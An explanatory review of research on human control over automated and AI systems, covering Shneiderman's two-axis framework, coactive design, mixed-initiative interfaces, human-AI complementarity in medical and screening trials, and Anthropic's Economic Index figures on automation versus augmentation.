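People rarely spell out the argument behind this assumption, but it goes roughly like this:

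1. A task consists of a fixed set of decisions.
2. Either the person or the machine makes each decision.
3. A person's control is the share of the decisions that he or she makes.
4. So the more decisions the machine makes, the less control the person has.

On this view, someone who leaves seven of ten decisions to a machine keeps 30 per cent of the control. Critics have given reasons to doubt all three premises.

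### Shneiderman's two axes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, admits that one of his textbooks repeated this one-dimensional picture. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he put human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, so a system can be high on both.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Taking a picture with a phone |
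| **Low human control** | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

Systems with low automation and high human control suit activities that people want to master, while those with high automation and low human control suit actions that leave no time for a person to intervene. Shneiderman is mainly interested in systems that are high on both, which he thinks are needed for complex and poorly understood tasks.

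A phone's camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaky hands. The user sees the picture before taking it, chooses the moment, and can crop or brighten it afterwards. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen to refocus.

An elevator passenger chooses a floor, and a computer does nearly everything else, including work that a human operator used to do. The computer coordinates the cars and opens the doors only at a floor. A lit button confirms the request, a display shows the car's progress, and firefighters can override the system.

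Neither the photographer nor the passenger makes most of the decisions, but both can quickly tell whether they are getting what they want. Choosing the aperture by hand would probably give most people less control over how the picture turns out, so control can't simply be the share of decisions a person makes.

Shneiderman also warns against too much automation and too much human control, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of over-automation. Its designers were so confident in one of its automatic systems that the pilots' manual did not mention it. Aircraft prevent one form of over-control by allowing reverse thrust only after a sensor in the landing gear detects the ground, because a pilot who could engage it in mid-air might make a deadly mistake.

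The framework has no way to measure control, and Shneiderman lists this as work still to do. As a result, the same device can fall into different quadrants. He uses anti-lock brakes as an example of low human control in one place and of high control with high automation in another. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a word processor with a spelling checker as low on control, although Shneiderman thinks designers of spelling checkers have carefully preserved human control.

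The trade-off also appears in one of his own examples, a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. In the version with low automation and high control, patients squeeze a trigger to control the dose, and the pump then blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes. In the version he prefers, patients still squeeze the trigger, but the pump sets the dose using sensors and machine learning. This may well be safer and relieve pain better, but patients no longer decide how much to take, so it is odd to rate their control just as high.

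Control is harder to keep when the machine makes an open-ended decision. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to charge new customers only for the days they use. This instruction leaves open whether the day of joining counts and what happens to someone who cancels and comes back. The agent has to decide both, and the programmer can't check the result at a glance as a photographer can. To control these choices, the programmer first has to know that they exist, and finding out takes some of the time that the agent was meant to save.

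Shneiderman accepts that tasks involving creative decisions are still at the "research frontier". His detailed examples are mostly familiar devices such as thermostats and dishwashers. They show that people can automate some tasks without losing control, but not that designers can prevent a loss of control in creative work.

### The work that automation creates

The one-dimensional argument also assumes that a machine can take over part of a task without changing the rest. This assumption is called the substitution principle, or the substitution myth by its critics. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) draw on this criticism to challenge lists like Fitts's, which set out what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). They argue that designers can't get people and machines to work together by deciding who does what, because automation changes the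 work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) compares what designers promise with what tends to happen. A machine that takes over some of people's work also gives them new things to keep track of, often at the wrong moment. Organisations then use any improvement to demand more or faster work, which David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems. A programmer whose agent finishes a change in ten minutes may have six changes to specify and review in an afternoon.

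In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) explain where this extra work comes from. They call someone dependent if that person lacks something needed to do an activity competently alone, such as a skill, knowledge or time. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. For example, a blind person may rely on a guide dog to find a safe path, but this creates a new task, because someone has to direct the dog.

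Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the activity can't go ahead unless someone deals with them. Others are "soft", meaning they are opportunities to do the activity better. An agent can't finish the billing change properly until somebody decides who counts as a new customer. It could manage without knowing that last year's change broke the refund reports, but it would probably do better if the programmer mentioned it.

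Johnson and colleagues want designers to support these relationships by giving machines three properties:

- Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and what state it is in.
- Predictability means that they can tell what it will do next.
- Directability means that they can change what it does.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already proposed directability and observability, which included seeing the machine's next steps. A coding agent could provide all of this with a short list of the files it has read, a plan, and a way to edit the plan or stop the work. A 3,000-line log would show everything but help very little. The system on the 737 MAX did badly in all these respects, since pilots did not know about it and had no training in overriding it.

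Johnson's team applied its method in a virtual robotics contest where 26 teams from eight countries competed at three tasks. The contest was a demanding trial, but it compared whole teams, so it couldn't isolate the design method's contribution.

Bradshaw and colleagues also divide "autonomy" into self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to manage by itself) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their engineers allowed, because a failure would have been expensive. A machine can therefore become more capable without its operators losing control, as long as they don't let it use that capability without them.

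Automation always creates new coordination work, but sometimes that work is unimportant. When automatic elevators replaced operators, for example, passengers just had to press buttons. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some manufacturing jobs. They also expected machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, which looks dated in 2026. But their argument about coordination doesn't depend on that expectation, since even two equally skilled programmers have to keep each other informed.

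### Sliders or agents

Shneiderman had argued about control long before he drew his two axes. In 1997 he publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory twice, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). He defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, see the effect immediately and can reverse it. One of his examples plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders. Some odd lines in the display turned out to represent drug raids, in which the police had brought everyone in on the same day. He thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might spot.

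Maes thought people would have to delegate to software agents, which learn a user's interests and act without waiting for a command, because the web was too disorganised and changed too fast for anyone to lay it out on a screen. One of her laboratory's agents sold second-hand CDs. Its owner could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only near the end of two months. Maes admitted that delegating gives up some control, but she didn't mind as long as somebody did the job well enough. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would leave the repairs to a mechanic.

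Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He objected that talk of intelligent agents makes the computer sound responsible for failures that programmers or operators cause. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but saw no reason to treat agents differently from other software.

Shneiderman and Maes ended up agreeing more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement a good interface and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts out of sight, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. They also had different uses in mind, since Maes had deliberately chosen tasks in which a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a web page.

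Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the debate, and most of the pictures came out blurred because it had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use agents well. By 2020 he was using the camera as one of his examples of high control. On a phone, the user can preview the picture and tap on the subject, which makes the automation much easier to observe and direct.

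### When to act, ask or stay silent

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted to combine direct manipulation with agents. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve principles for software in which either the person or the computer can take the initiative. He tested them in LookOut, a program that analysed each email the user opened to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

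Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is its value in each possible situation weighted by the probability of that situation. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, an option's expected utility is *p* times its value if the user wants one, plus (1 − *p*) times its value if not. Horvitz used symbols for the values, so the numbers here are invented:

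| Option | Value if wanted | Value if not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |

At a probability of 0.1, the computer should do nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.9. At 0.6, it should ask, because asking has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for acting and 0.4 for doing nothing. At 0.9, it should act. Asking is best between 0.2 and 0.8. If questions annoy the user more, so that the expected utility of asking falls to 0.6, the computer should ask only between 0.4 and 0.6.

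Higher stakes also change the thresholds. Suppose acting wrongly would delete important files, so its value is −9, while asking is still worth 0.8. The computer should then act without asking only if it estimates more than a 98 per cent chance that the action is right.

This rule sets the level of automation separately for each decision, and the person and the computer can settle a decision together. LookOut's users could also set the values or thresholds. Someone who raises a threshold controls how the computer handles all meetings without deciding about any particular one.

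But the example assumes that people answer questions correctly. In Anthropic's experiment, about 86 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command. If users approved unwanted deletions that often, asking about one would be worth about −7.8 instead of 0.8, and asking would never be the best option. The computer should then delete the files if it is more than about 91 per cent sure the user wants that, and otherwise leave them alone.

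### What the levels are for

Defenders of levels of automation can reply that the levels are a design aid and were never a theory of teamwork. Shneiderman himself quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In a later journal issue on the subject, which EE World summarises, Sheridan doubted that dividing functions between people and machines could become a science. He expected the design of large systems to depend mostly on experience, art, and trial and error.

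The engineer David Kaber, whose article opened that issue, defended levels of automation as handy and was reluctant to discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model with poor predictions isn't very handy, and that having no alternative is a bad reason to keep it. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, levels didn't help them decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or one that coordinates the rest, or whether one operator should handle these exchanges or the whole crew should share them. Anyone supervising a team of AI agents now faces similar questions.

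Some of the criticism is really about misuse of the levels. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning the debate over how to define them. In the passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the board also complained that people often misinterpret Sheridan's scale as a set of steps towards full autonomy. Shneiderman makes a similar mistake when he calls full automation the underlying goal of the four-stage model. The paper that introduced the model recommends that computers only advise on risky decisions where a person may have to take over.

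Levels of automation are still useful for stating whether a machine needs consent before it acts, but they don't show whether the person giving consent understands the action or could have changed it.

### What users of coding agents do

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. This fits Shneiderman's view better than the one-dimensional picture, under which people who let an agent do more by itself should intervene less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent that runs for longer gives people more occasions to interrupt.

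Users reject a far larger share of the agent's plans than of its requests for permission, which also gives some support to Johnson and colleagues' point about predictability. Users can see from a plan what the agent is going to do while it is still easy to change.

Many users wrote standing rules to avoid these requests, and they seem to have given up control for convenience. Unless they supervise the work in some other way, the one-dimensional picture describes them well. A designer can also offer control that people don't use effectively, as with the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

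### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators, while Johnson and colleagues want robots to be less like remote-controlled tools and more like interdependent teammates. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) extend the teammate view to AI in general and argue that developers should choose and build an AI's capabilities so that it works well in a team.

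The two sides recommend much the same designs. Shneiderman asks for constant feedback, progress indicators and reversible actions, which would make a machine more observable, predictable and directable. Bradshaw and colleagues agree with him that only people can be responsible for the consequences.

"Teammate" describes the work of using an agent better than "tool" does, because someone has to tell the agent which customers are new and check that it has interpreted the instructions correctly. But "teammate" also suggests loyalty and shared responsibility, and a company can't hold an agent to account for sending out the wrong bills. "Tool" makes it clearer that the company is responsible for them.

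Shneiderman believes that human-like descriptions also mislead designers and users. This is plausible, since a programmer who thinks of an agent as a colleague might expect it to raise doubts about the refund rule. He offered no experiment to support the claim in the 1997 debate, although he ended by urging researchers to study real users doing real tasks.

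## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

Licklider claimed in print only that a person and a computer would do better together than the person alone, but in his 1957 manuscript he claimed that they would do better than either alone. People still confuse these claims, but a pair can easily do better than the person without doing better than the machine. For example, a clerk with a calculator is better at long division than a clerk without one, yet most of the remaining mistakes come from the clerk pressing the wrong key.

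*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2026 paper, formally defines complementarity for a given task and set of cases as the pair having a lower error than either the person or the AI alone. The same doctor and AI could therefore have complementarity for X-rays but not for blood tests. A pair that does better than the person but not the AI is still useful where a person has to make the decision anyway, for legal or practical reasons. But where the AI could do the work alone, an employer who checks only whether the pair does better than the person may be paying for human involvement that makes the results worse.

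### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time and a person 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Both are right in 72 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 2 per cent. They disagree in the other 26 per cent, and one of them must be right because there are only two answers. These disagreements consist of 18 per cent of all cases, where the AI is right, and 8 per cent, where the person is right.

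If the person has the final say and changes nothing when the two agree, the pair scores 72 per cent plus the disagreements the person settles correctly. To beat the AI's 90 per cent, the person has to settle more than 18 of every 26 disagreements correctly, or about 69 per cent, which means doing better than they would by always siding with the AI.

The table shows how the threshold changes if the person and the AI make more of the same mistakes, or if the AI improves. The first six rows are percentages of all cases.

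| | AI at 90%, independent errors | AI at 90%, more shared errors | AI at 99%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 76 | 79.2 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 14 | 19.8 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| All disagreements | 26 | 18 | 20.6 |
| Best possible score for the pair | 98 | 94 | 99.8 |
| Disagreements to settle correctly just to match the AI | 69% | 78% | 96% |

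When a person and an AI often make the same mistakes, the person can correct fewer of the AI's, and nothing prompts a second look when both are wrong. If the AI erred only where the person also erred, the pair could never do better than the AI alone.

Information that only the person has can make the pair more accurate than the AI alone. For example, a patient may have told the doctor about a medicine that is missing from the notes. Suppose only the doctor is right in eight of every hundred cases, and facts like this settle three of them. If the doctor overrules the AI in those three cases and otherwise accepts its answer, the pair's accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the times they do it. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, the doctor is right in only 8 of 26 disagreements,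 so they have to choose carefully which answers to overrule.

Confidence is an unreliable guide to whether the person or the machine should decide a case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that the pair can't generally tell from predictions alone who has the advantage on which cases, even if each party's stated probabilities are accurate on average. The pair needs either independent errors or experience of who tends to be right about what.

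*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for this calculation. In this study of skin conditions, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answers with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 219 of the 736 decisions, only the physician or only the AI was right at first, and the AI was right in 171 of those. To beat the AI alone, the physicians therefore needed to end up right in more than 78 per cent of these cases, but they did so in 141, or 64 per cent. The same counts imply that the AI alone scored 87.5 per cent, about 5 points more than the physicians did with its help.

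### What the pooled experiments found

The best-known test of both claims is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

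Pairs of a person and a machine outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Vaccaro and colleagues call the first result "human augmentation", although it concerns scores on a task rather than the comprehension Engelbart had in mind.

The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, where the average effect was −0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19. That gain was based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea from the person with routine filling-in that a machine does well. In most of the decision experiments, however, the AI and the person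 each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

It mattered even more who was better alone. Pairs gained 0.46 over the better party when that was the person, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
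| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know birds can also tell when the AI has misidentified one, whereas people who can barely recognise a fake review can't tell when the AI has misjudged it. Assuming that people and the AI made independent errors on the reviews, people settled about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but needed to settle 69 per cent correctly to match the AI alone.

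Few of these experiments used anything like a current AI system. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the figures. Across 420 papers, nearly all of them new, human-AI pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone, by 0.35.

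Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten could not be used to test for complementarity. Comparing the pairs with the better of two noisy averages also makes them look slightly worse than they are, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 0.35. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the earlier suggestion about creative work. The researchers warn that this is a correlation, and that their agents may have misread some papers.

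Despite the average loss, some recent combinations of person and machine have done substantially better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of person and model working alone. All of them also had advice from a conventional ordering algorithm. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts explaining end-of-life care. Health professionals gave a medical validity rating of 4 points or more to an estimated 85 per cent of AI drafts revised by a physician, 65 per cent of texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent of unrevised AI drafts. The study took place at one hospital and did not measure whether families understood the texts better.

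### Kidney specialists and GPT-5

Medicine has some of the most careful comparisons of clinicians, AI and the two together. For *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 clinicians, most of them French and three quarters of them kidney specialists. Each clinician worked through up to ten complex written cases and proposed up to three diagnoses for each case. Just over half of the clinicians, chosen at random, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could change their answers.

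Clinicians included the correct diagnosis 37.2 per cent of the time without AI and 57.5 per cent of the time with it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1 per cent of the time. The trial therefore strongly supports the claim that clinicians do better with AI than without it, but contradicts the claim that the two together do better than AI alone.

The missing 20 points were lost mainly because clinicians often did not adopt GPT-5's correct diagnoses. In 178 answers the clinician was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the clinician switched to the correct diagnosis in only 85. Mistaken suggestions turned only one of 69 correct answers wrong, so these clinicians would have done better to trust the AI more.

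Before they saw any suggestion, the clinicians in the AI group were right only 25.4 per cent of the time, well below the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise, or the groups may have differed. The AI group's 20-point lead over the other group is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than its 32-point improvement between first and second answers. The benefit in a hospital could be smaller, because the written cases gave tidy information about a single illness and the clinicians without AI apparently had no reference works.

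A newer trial found the opposite problem, with signs that physicians relied far too heavily on the AI. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a September report on 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, half of whom used Prof. Valmed, an AI system approved for medical use in Europe. Those who used it made the right first choice of diagnosis in 33.3 per cent of cases, compared with 35.0 per cent for physicians who used their normal methods. The AI alone also scored 33.3 per cent. Physicians using the AI took 94 seconds a case instead of 206, and their confidence rose to 57 per cent. The trial included only three cases, so a different choice of illnesses could have changed the accuracy figures considerably.

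Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh's team, in which access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores for diagnostic reasoning. In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on that result by redesigning how the AI and the physician worked together.

| Trial | Measure | Clinicians | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
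| Goh's team | Reasoning score (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Reasoning score | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct multiple-choice answer | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Prof. Valmed trial | Correct first diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The two figures for Everett's physicians with AI come from two ways of working. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, according to the paper's abstract. Clinicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone on these measures in any of the five trials.

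### Why good advice gets lost

Recognising a correct diagnosis takes some of the same knowledge as making it. A doctor who has never considered a rare kidney disease may find an AI's suggestion of it far-fetched for the same reason they didn't think of it themselves. Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews in which physicians described checking an AI's output against their own reasoning. Checking this way is sensible if the reasoning is sound, but it also filters out the suggestions physicians most need.

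Experts can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one standard measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet showing them its assessment did not improve their accuracy on average. The assessment helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist wasn't, but it made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

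Radiologists in a 2023 study cited by Margondai and colleagues also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own. Both assessments were based on the same image, so whatever made one wrong could have made the other wrong too. Someone who ignores this will take agreement as stronger confirmation than it is. Other people follow the AI's advice even when it is wrong, as with automation bias. When a supposed AI gave radiologists wrong assessments of mammograms, their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent.

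In Chanda's study, sources made physicians more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. When the physicians had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 77 per cent of cases if they judged that a source supported it, compared with 34 per cent if no source seemed to. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 35 per cent of cases if they judged that a source supported the AI, compared with 92 per cent if no source seemed to.

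The physicians correctly noticed that the AI's answers were less reliable when no source seemed to support them, but their distrust of these answers still lowered their accuracy. Among cases where either the AI or the physician had been right, but not both, the AI was right in 121 of 144 when a source seemed to support it and in 50 of 75 when none did. In those 75 cases, the physicians had been right in 25 and ended up right in 40, whereas always accepting the AI's answer would have made them right in 50.

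Training might help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians took a course on using AI. Those with AI then scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those without, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the course.

### Giving whole cases to one party

Another approach is to decide in advance who handles each case, which prevents disagreements. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person is right 80 per cent, and 80 of every 100 cases are routine. The AI gets 97 per cent of the routine cases right and the person 82. The AI gets 62 per cent of the 20 unusual cases right and the person 72. If the AI takes the routine cases and the person the unusual ones, together they get 92 of the 100 cases right. The person sees only a fifth of the cases and never has to judge the AI's advice.

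Dividing questions between people and a machine works only if somebody can tell beforehand which will do better on each. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested several rules for assigning questions to people or to an AI model. On one set of 717 questions, the better model was right 53.4 per cent of the time and unaided people 46.1. People and the model evidently knew different things, since a perfect rule, which always chose whichever would be right, would have scored 70.4 per cent. But no tested rule predicted who would be right well enough to beat the model alone, and the best only matched its 53.4 per cent.

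An organisation can also use such rules to save labour. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method that releases as many AI answers as possible without further review, while keeping their error rate under a set limit, and sends the rest to experts. Experts first have to grade enough of the AI's answers to show where it is reliable. The method is designed to automate work, so it can succeed even if the pair is no more accurate than the experts alone, as long as the experts have fewer cases to handle.

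Taken to its limit, the approach gives the AI every case. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, even those using AI, at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they relied partly on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. Two of the four have financial interests in companies that would benefit. Their evidence comes mostly from written cases and simulations, where the AI is given the relevant facts and doesn't have to get them from a patient. They make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

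### Second readers in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. That makes it fairly easy to add an AI or replace a reader with one, and to count the cancers each arrangement finds.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskier ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women, half of whom had the usual two readers instead. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent with the usual screening, and both cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI.

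This is among the strongest evidence that AI can improve medical work outside a simulation. It doesn't establish complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. The margins of error overlap, so the pair's advantage over AI alone may be due to chance.

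ScreenTrustCAD also kept the readers' errors as independent as possible. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram the AI scored above a set risk went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so no one person could dismiss the AI's warning. This arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists did by themselves.

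Second readings are most useful if the readers miss different things, and there is some evidence that radiologists and AI do. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, at least one radiologist doing a first reading missed 15 of 95 cancers, and the AI missed 8. Seven of the AI's eight misses were masses, and the cancers it missed were smaller on average. The radiologists' misses included four asymmetries, a type of finding the AI never missed.

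### AI that criticises before the decision is final

Everett and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 designed to work as a collaborator. It made its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's, and commented on where they agreed and differed. Some physicians saw the AI's assessment first, while others gave their own answer before consulting it.

Both groups did better than physicians with ordinary reference works, who scored 75 per cent. Those who saw the AI first scored 85 per cent and the others 82. Neither result differed significantly from the AI's own score, but that score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate gap. Seeing the AI first also led to better final diagnoses and next steps. This conflicts with the common advice to make up your own mind before consulting a machine, at least if the aim is immediate accuracy.

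In the other arrangement, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. An AI influenced in this way shares more of the physician's errors, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the physician is right. A designer could avoid this by running the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's answer.

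The largest test with real patients took place in Kenya, where GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background as they typed. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* then followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. ReachMD reports that clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better records, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of the others. With only about a hundred failures in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Neither study had the AI treat patients by itself, so they can test only whether clinicians do better with it than without it.

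## How the distinction applies to AI assistants, tasks and jobs

Experiments on complementarity use tasks that researchers have chosen, so they don't show how much of their own work people hand over to AI, or how that affects jobs. AI companies can see some of this in their usage records, and Anthropic publishes figures from its records in a series of reports called the Economic Index.

### Five kinds of conversation

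Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five kinds, which it groups under automation and augmentation.

| Kind | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then sends corrections until the result is right | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on something with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
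| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration differ only slightly. In Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the user had rewritten a sentence before asking again, the conversation might well have counted as task iteration.

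Anthropic is measuring its own product and has an interest in the results. It also uses Claude to do the sorting, by asking it questions about anonymised transcripts. The figures cover only Claude users, who do far more programming than most workers.

In the first report, from February 2025, augmentation led automation by 57 per cent to 43 (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). Anthropic (2026) later gave slightly different figures for January 2025 and tracked the split through the year. The table covers Claude's chat product. Its August totals are calculated from the changes that Anthropic reported for November, and a few conversations fit neither group.

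| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory that carries over between conversations, may have made use more collaborative again after August, but it still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation. Three samples are little evidence for a trend, and augmentation rose slightly again in the next sample, from February 2026. The mix of users was also changing. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

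Anthropic found that coding was shifting from the chat product, where people had tended to collaborate with Claude, to more automated uses elsewhere. Augmentation can therefore hold steady in the chat product while automation grows across all uses of Claude.

Companies can also connect their own software to Claude, so that a program sends the requests. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77 per cent of this programmatic use as automation and 12 per cent as augmentation. Landymore, in *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI's Effects on Job Market*, described the first figure as 77 per cent of businesses, but the Index samples transcripts, so a company that sends a million requests counts for far more than one that sends a hundred. A high automation figure is also to be expected, because a program that sorts invoices overnight does so without any discussion. Anyone who uses the results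 in the morning does not appear in the transcript.

The automated share of programmatic use had fallen sharply by February 2026. Some of the drop may reflect a change in what Anthropic was counting. Claude Code had come to make up much of this traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that the Index labels separately.

Anthropic guessed in 2025 that experienced users would automate more. In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer directives than newer users. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users more often skip approvals. Neither result shows that experience changed users' habits, because people who found Claude useless presumably left before becoming experienced.

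### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The report groups the chat product with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work other than programming, and Claude Code scored an average of 0.37 points higher than that group. The gap appeared in 26 of the 31 types of output and was 0.53 points for scripts and snippets of code.

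About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kind of task. The rest came from differences in what they were making. The difference in delegation was clearest for blog posts. For similar requests, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt.

Model choice doesn't explain the difference. Claude Code users choose Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range model, Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Who uses the product may also matter. Someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post is probably already keen on delegating, and might give short orders in a chat window too.

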